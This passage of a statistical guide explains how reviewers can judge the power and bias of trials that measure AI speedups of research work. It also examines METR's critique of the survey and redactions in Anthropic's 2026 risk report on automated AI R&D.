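A reviewer can often work out from a finished trial's published numbers how small a speedup it could detect. Suppose a lab reports that AI made its researchers 1.3× as fast, with a p-value of 0.03. If AI made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from 1× 3% of the time. On a bell curve, a p-value of 0.03 corresponds to 2.17 standard errors. The log of 1.3 is 0.262, so the standard error is 0.262/2.17, or about 0.12. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives about 0.34, which is the log of the minimum detectable speedup, 1.4×. The example lab would get about the same minimum from a parallel trial with all 300 researchers.

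The 95% interval for this result runs from 1.03× to 1.65×, so the lab has some evidence that AI helps but very little evidence about how much it helps.

### Reading a result that is not significant

The table shows two trials at the example lab, neither of which found a significant effect.

| Trial | Estimate | 95% interval | Power calculated from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomizes 300 people | 1.05× | 0.84× to 1.32× | 7% |
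| Randomizes 6,000 tasks | 1.02× | 0.99× to 1.05× | 24% |

The first trial rules out a 1.5× speedup but not 1.2×, so a lab that would act on a 1.2× speedup has learned little. The second rules out any speedup above 1.05× for the people and tasks it studied, which is a strong finding. A reviewer should decide which speedups would change a decision and then check whether the interval includes them.

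Reviewers sometimes ask for the power of the finished trial, calculated as if the observed effect were the true one. This number only restates the p-value. An estimate at the significance threshold gives a power of 50%, so any result that falls short of the threshold gives less, however large the trial was. Both trials in the table would look far too small, including the one that measured the speedup to within about 3%. Gelman and Carlin (2014) add in *Beyond Power Calculations* that people often use such calculations to explain away results they don't like.

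The confidence interval accounts only for chance error, so it can't rule out a larger speedup on tasks that people kept out of the study, as many developers did in METR's late-2025 trial.

### Why significant results exaggerate

Gelman and Carlin recommend a different calculation, which is most useful when a result is significant. The reviewer picks a plausible true effect using evidence from outside the trial, then imagines repeating the trial many times with the same standard error. The calculation gives the trial's power, the chance that a significant estimate would have the wrong sign, and the average amount by which significant estimates would overstate the effect.

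Suppose the true speedup in the opening example is 1.1×, or 0.095 in logs. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the power is:

power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − δ/SE) + Φ(−1.96 − δ/SE)

Here δ/SE is 0.095/0.12, or 0.79. The first two terms give the chance of a significant speedup, 12.2%, and the last gives the chance of a significant slowdown, 0.3%. Out of 1,000 such trials, about 122 would show a significant speedup, three a significant slowdown, and 875 no significant effect. About 2.4% of the significant results (3 out of 125) would have the wrong sign.

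A bigger problem is that any significant speedup from this trial will greatly overstate the true speedup of 1.1×, because an estimate has to reach 1.27× to be significant. The average significant estimate is about 1.34×, which is 3.1 times the true effect on the log scale.

| True speedup | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Typical significant estimate | Exaggeration (log scale) |
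|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05× | 7% | 13% | 1.33× | 5.9 times |
| 1.1× | 12% | 2.4% | 1.34× | 3.1 times |
| 1.17× | 26% | 0.2% | 1.36× | 2.0 times |
| 1.4× | 80% | Almost none | 1.46× | 1.1 times |
| 2× | Over 99% | Almost none | 2.00× | None |

If a lab withholds all AI and the true speedup is around 2×, its trial has little risk of missing the effect or greatly exaggerating it. If the lab uses the same design to measure the effect of its newest model, and the true speedup is near 1.17×, the trial will usually fail to detect it. When the trial does detect an effect, the estimated log speedup will be about twice the true one.

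Low power is common. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median medical trial in its data had only 13% power against the true effect, which implies that significant results from such a trial overstate the effect by a factor of 2.9. Wrong signs are rarer, and *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) finds them very unlikely once power exceeds 30%. But at 40% power, significant results still overstate the effect by a factor of 1.58, according to *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019).

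An exaggerated result can also make the next trial too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes how researchers plan a follow-up around an inflated estimate, recruit too few patients and then conclude that the first result failed to replicate. If the example lab randomized tasks to confirm its 1.34× estimate, it would plan for about 140 tasks. Detecting the true 1.1× effect takes 1,330 tasks, so the follow-up would have a 15% chance of detecting it.

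The answer depends heavily on which true effect the reviewer considers plausible. Gelman and Carlin analyze a study that found a 17-point difference in women's voting preferences between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. Polls during the election campaign had moved very little, so they took 2 points as the upper end of what was plausible. With a true effect of 2 points, the study had 6% power, a 24% chance that a significant result would have the wrong sign, and an exaggeration factor of 9.7. Someone who had assumed a true effect of 17 points would have seen much less wrong with the study. Serious estimates of AI speedups differ several-fold, so the reviewer should try a range of values and not just the one the lab prefers.

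Some statisticians doubt that the method is useful. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these error rates don't help researchers design or interpret studies, and prefers testing whether an effect exceeds the smallest size that would matter. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he would not typically use the tools because he doesn't want to summarize results by statistical significance at all. A test against a minimum effect would be just as discouraging for the lab in the opening example, because its interval starts at 1.03× and so it hasn't shown that the speedup exceeds even 1.1×.

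The exaggeration comes from looking only at significant results. If a lab commits in advance to publishing every trial, its estimates are right on average even when each one is noisy. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the lab ran trials it didn't publish.

### Trials with a dozen teams

A p-value or interval can also be wrong because the analyst miscalculated the standard error, which is easy to do when the lab randomizes only a few teams. Suppose six teams work with AI and six without. The usual formula for clustered standard errors measures how far each team's result is from the average of its condition. That average is calculated from the same six teams, so it tends to be too close to their results, and the formula understates the variance by a sixth. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small for so few teams. With both mistakes, the chance of a significant result when the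 AI has no effect is about 10% instead of 5%.

With six teams in each condition, the correction is to divide by five instead of six when estimating each condition's variance, and to use the t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which replaces 1.96 with 2.23. Together, these changes make the interval about 25% wider. For more complicated designs, software with small-sample corrections for clustered errors does the equivalent. An uneven split makes the problem worse. If only three of the 12 teams work without AI, the uncorrected method gives false positives about 16% of the time, because the estimated standard error depends mostly on how much those three teams happen to differ from one another.

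A permutation test avoids these formulas. If AI made no difference to anyone, each team would have produced the same output in either condition, so the analyst can relabel the teams and recalculate the difference between conditions. With 12 teams, six in each condition, there are 924 possible labelings. If 30 of them give a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction, the p-value is 30/924, or 3.2%.

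The relabeling has to follow the procedure the lab actually used:

- If the lab paired similar teams and flipped a coin for each pair, the analyst may swap labels only within pairs. Six pairs allow 64 assignments, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 3.1%. With five pairs it is 6.3%, so the trial could never reach significance at 5%.
- If the lab redrew assignments that looked unbalanced, the analyst has to discard the same ones.
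- If the lab randomized teams, the analyst has to move whole teams. Shuffling 120 people individually, when they work in teams of ten with the assumed correlation of 0.1, would produce false positives over 15% of the time.

The same test can provide a confidence interval for the speedup. The analyst divides the output of the AI teams by a candidate speedup, such as 1.2×, and repeats the test. If the test doesn't reject that speedup, it belongs in the interval. This assumes that AI multiplies every team's output by the same factor.

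With six unpaired teams, three in each condition, there are only 20 possible assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 10%. A reviewer who sees a significant result from so few teams should ask what the analyst assumed to get it.

### Simulating power from past task logs

Formulas for power leave out much of what happens in a real trial, such as tasks that run past the end date. A lab can estimate power more realistically by adding an imaginary speedup to the rehearsal on old records, and a reviewer can ask for the code and the results even if the records are confidential. Wickelmaier (2021), in *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests*, gives examples in the programming language R. For a trial that randomizes tasks, the procedure is:

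1. Take a stretch of past records as long as the planned trial. For each task, keep the person, the forecast, the hours and its place in the order in which that person worked.
2. Choose a speedup to test, such as 1.2×. Draw a log speedup for each person from a bell curve centered on 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the claim covers only this staff, shift the draws so that they average exactly 0.18.
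3. Assign tasks to conditions using the program that will run the real trial.
4. Multiply the hours of each no-AI task by that person's speedup, since the records show work done with AI. To imitate rule-breaking, leave a random 10% of these tasks unchanged.
5. Go through each person's tasks in order, adding up the hours, and mark as unfinished any task that would end after the trial does.
6. Run the planned analysis, including its rules for unfinished tasks and extreme values. Save the estimate and its 95% interval.
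7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 two thousand times. The power is the share of runs in which the interval excludes zero on the log scale.
8. Repeat everything with other speedups, and once with no speedup for anybody.

With 2,000 simulation runs, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2 percentage points. The minimum detectable speedup is the smallest speedup for which power reaches 80%.

The simulated trials with no speedup check the analysis. About 5% of them should give a significant result, and if 10% do, the intervals are too narrow. As *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) points out, the other simulated trials can also be used to calculate Gelman and Carlin's errors of sign and magnitude. The analyst keeps only the significant estimates, finds the share with the wrong sign, and divides the average size of all the estimates kept by the true log speedup.

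Step 4 makes the optimistic assumption that cheating is independent. A more cautious analyst would simulate people cheating on the longest no-AI tasks, or dropping them, and report how far the average estimate then falls below the speedup built into the simulation.

### Claims about subgroups

Labs will want to know who benefits most, and reports often claim that AI helped one group and not another. Such claims need far more data than the overall result. If the trial's N tasks come from two equal halves of the staff, say junior and senior researchers, each half supplies N/2 tasks. The variance of the difference between their log speedups is:

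4σ²/(N/2) + 4σ²/(N/2) = 16σ²/N

The estimated difference in speedup between two equal-sized groups has four times the variance of the overall estimate. The example lab can detect an overall speedup of 1.2× with 360 tasks, but it needs about 1,440 to detect that juniors' speedup is 1.2 times seniors' (1.31× against 1.09×, for example). If the difference is half as large on the log scale, the lab needs 16 times the original 360 tasks. Comparing a tenth of the staff with everyone else takes 11 times as many tasks as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

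When the lab randomizes people, the trial has little chance of detecting a difference between subgroups. Even with all 300 researchers in a parallel trial, the speedup in one half of the staff would have to be about 1.9 times the speedup in the other for the trial to detect the difference.

A common mistake when comparing groups is to test each one separately. Suppose a trial with 400 tasks, split evenly between juniors and seniors, finds a significant 1.25× speedup for juniors and a non-significant 1.10× speedup for seniors. This doesn't show that AI helps only juniors. The ratio of the two speedups is 1.14, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.45, so the groups may not differ at all. If AI gave both groups the same 1.2× speedup, there would be about a 50% chance that exactly one of them reached significance.

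A lab that checks ten unrelated ways of dividing its staff has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference when none exists, and any difference it finds will be exaggerated. A reviewer should treat a subgroup finding as an idea to test in the next trial unless the lab named the subgroup beforehand and tested the difference directly.

### Sixteen answers in a risk report

Labs often have much weaker evidence than a trial. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic concluded that none of the participants believed it could.

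METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a good model for judging such evidence. It classes the survey's small sample as a minor issue and the answer options as a significant one. The lowest option was "<50%", so a respondent who thought the chance was 45% gave the same answer as one who thought it was zero, and surveying a thousand people would not have fixed that. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

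METR also thought the survey's framing could nudge people toward understating what the model could do. The title included ASL-4, the safety level under discussion, and respondents were told at the start that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "<50%". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but following up only the alarming answers can only reduce their number. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR's original review objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR dropped the objection from its updated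 review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The sample size still limits what the survey can show. Even if all 16 had said no from the start, and Anthropic had picked them at random from a large staff, the 95% confidence interval for the share of staff who disagree would extend to about a fifth. With five of 16 disagreeing, as in the first round, the interval runs from 11% to 59%.

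METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. A reviewer of a withholding trial may likewise find that the lab's conclusion is probably true but that the trial does not establish it.

### What redaction keeps outsiders from checking

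METR's reviews in November 2026 raise a different problem, because METR saw far more than its readers could. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

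Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public report put the speedup of its research below a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public statement gave only a threshold, with no interval, so readers outside Anthropic could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97.

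In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify but refused to supply the missing material. White calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity, though a reason not to publish evidence, doesn't justify keeping it from a committee.

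Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies rarely make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A trial that withholds AI from researchers could produce such a claim. The lab could publish the number of tasks, the spread of their times and the method of assignment, since these reveal very little about how to train a model. Outsiders could then judge the trial's power even if the lab redacted every task description.

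### What the report of a trial has to disclose

A reviewer can judge a trial's power and its main sources of bias if the lab publishes the following:

- Which AI models it withheld, which ones people could still use, and the dates.
- The main outcome and the planned analysis, with proof that the lab fixed both before the trial began.
- The smallest speedup the trial was meant to detect, and the assumptions behind the sample size.
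- What the lab randomized, the odds of each condition, and any pairing, blocking or redrawing.
- The number of tasks, people and teams in each condition.
- How the lab chose participants, how many refused, and how many tasks people exempted or held back.
- The estimate, standard error and 95% interval for every planned outcome, with and without covariate adjustment.
- The residual spread of log task times in each condition, or the spread of output between people and the correlation within teams.
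- How often people used AI in each condition, and how the lab knows.
- Unfinished and abandoned tasks in each condition.
- How many times anyone looked at the results before the end, and the rule for stopping.
- Every subgroup and outcome the lab tested, and any other withholding trials it has run, including unpublished ones.
- What the lab redacted, and whether someone independent saw the complete data and could rerun the analysis.
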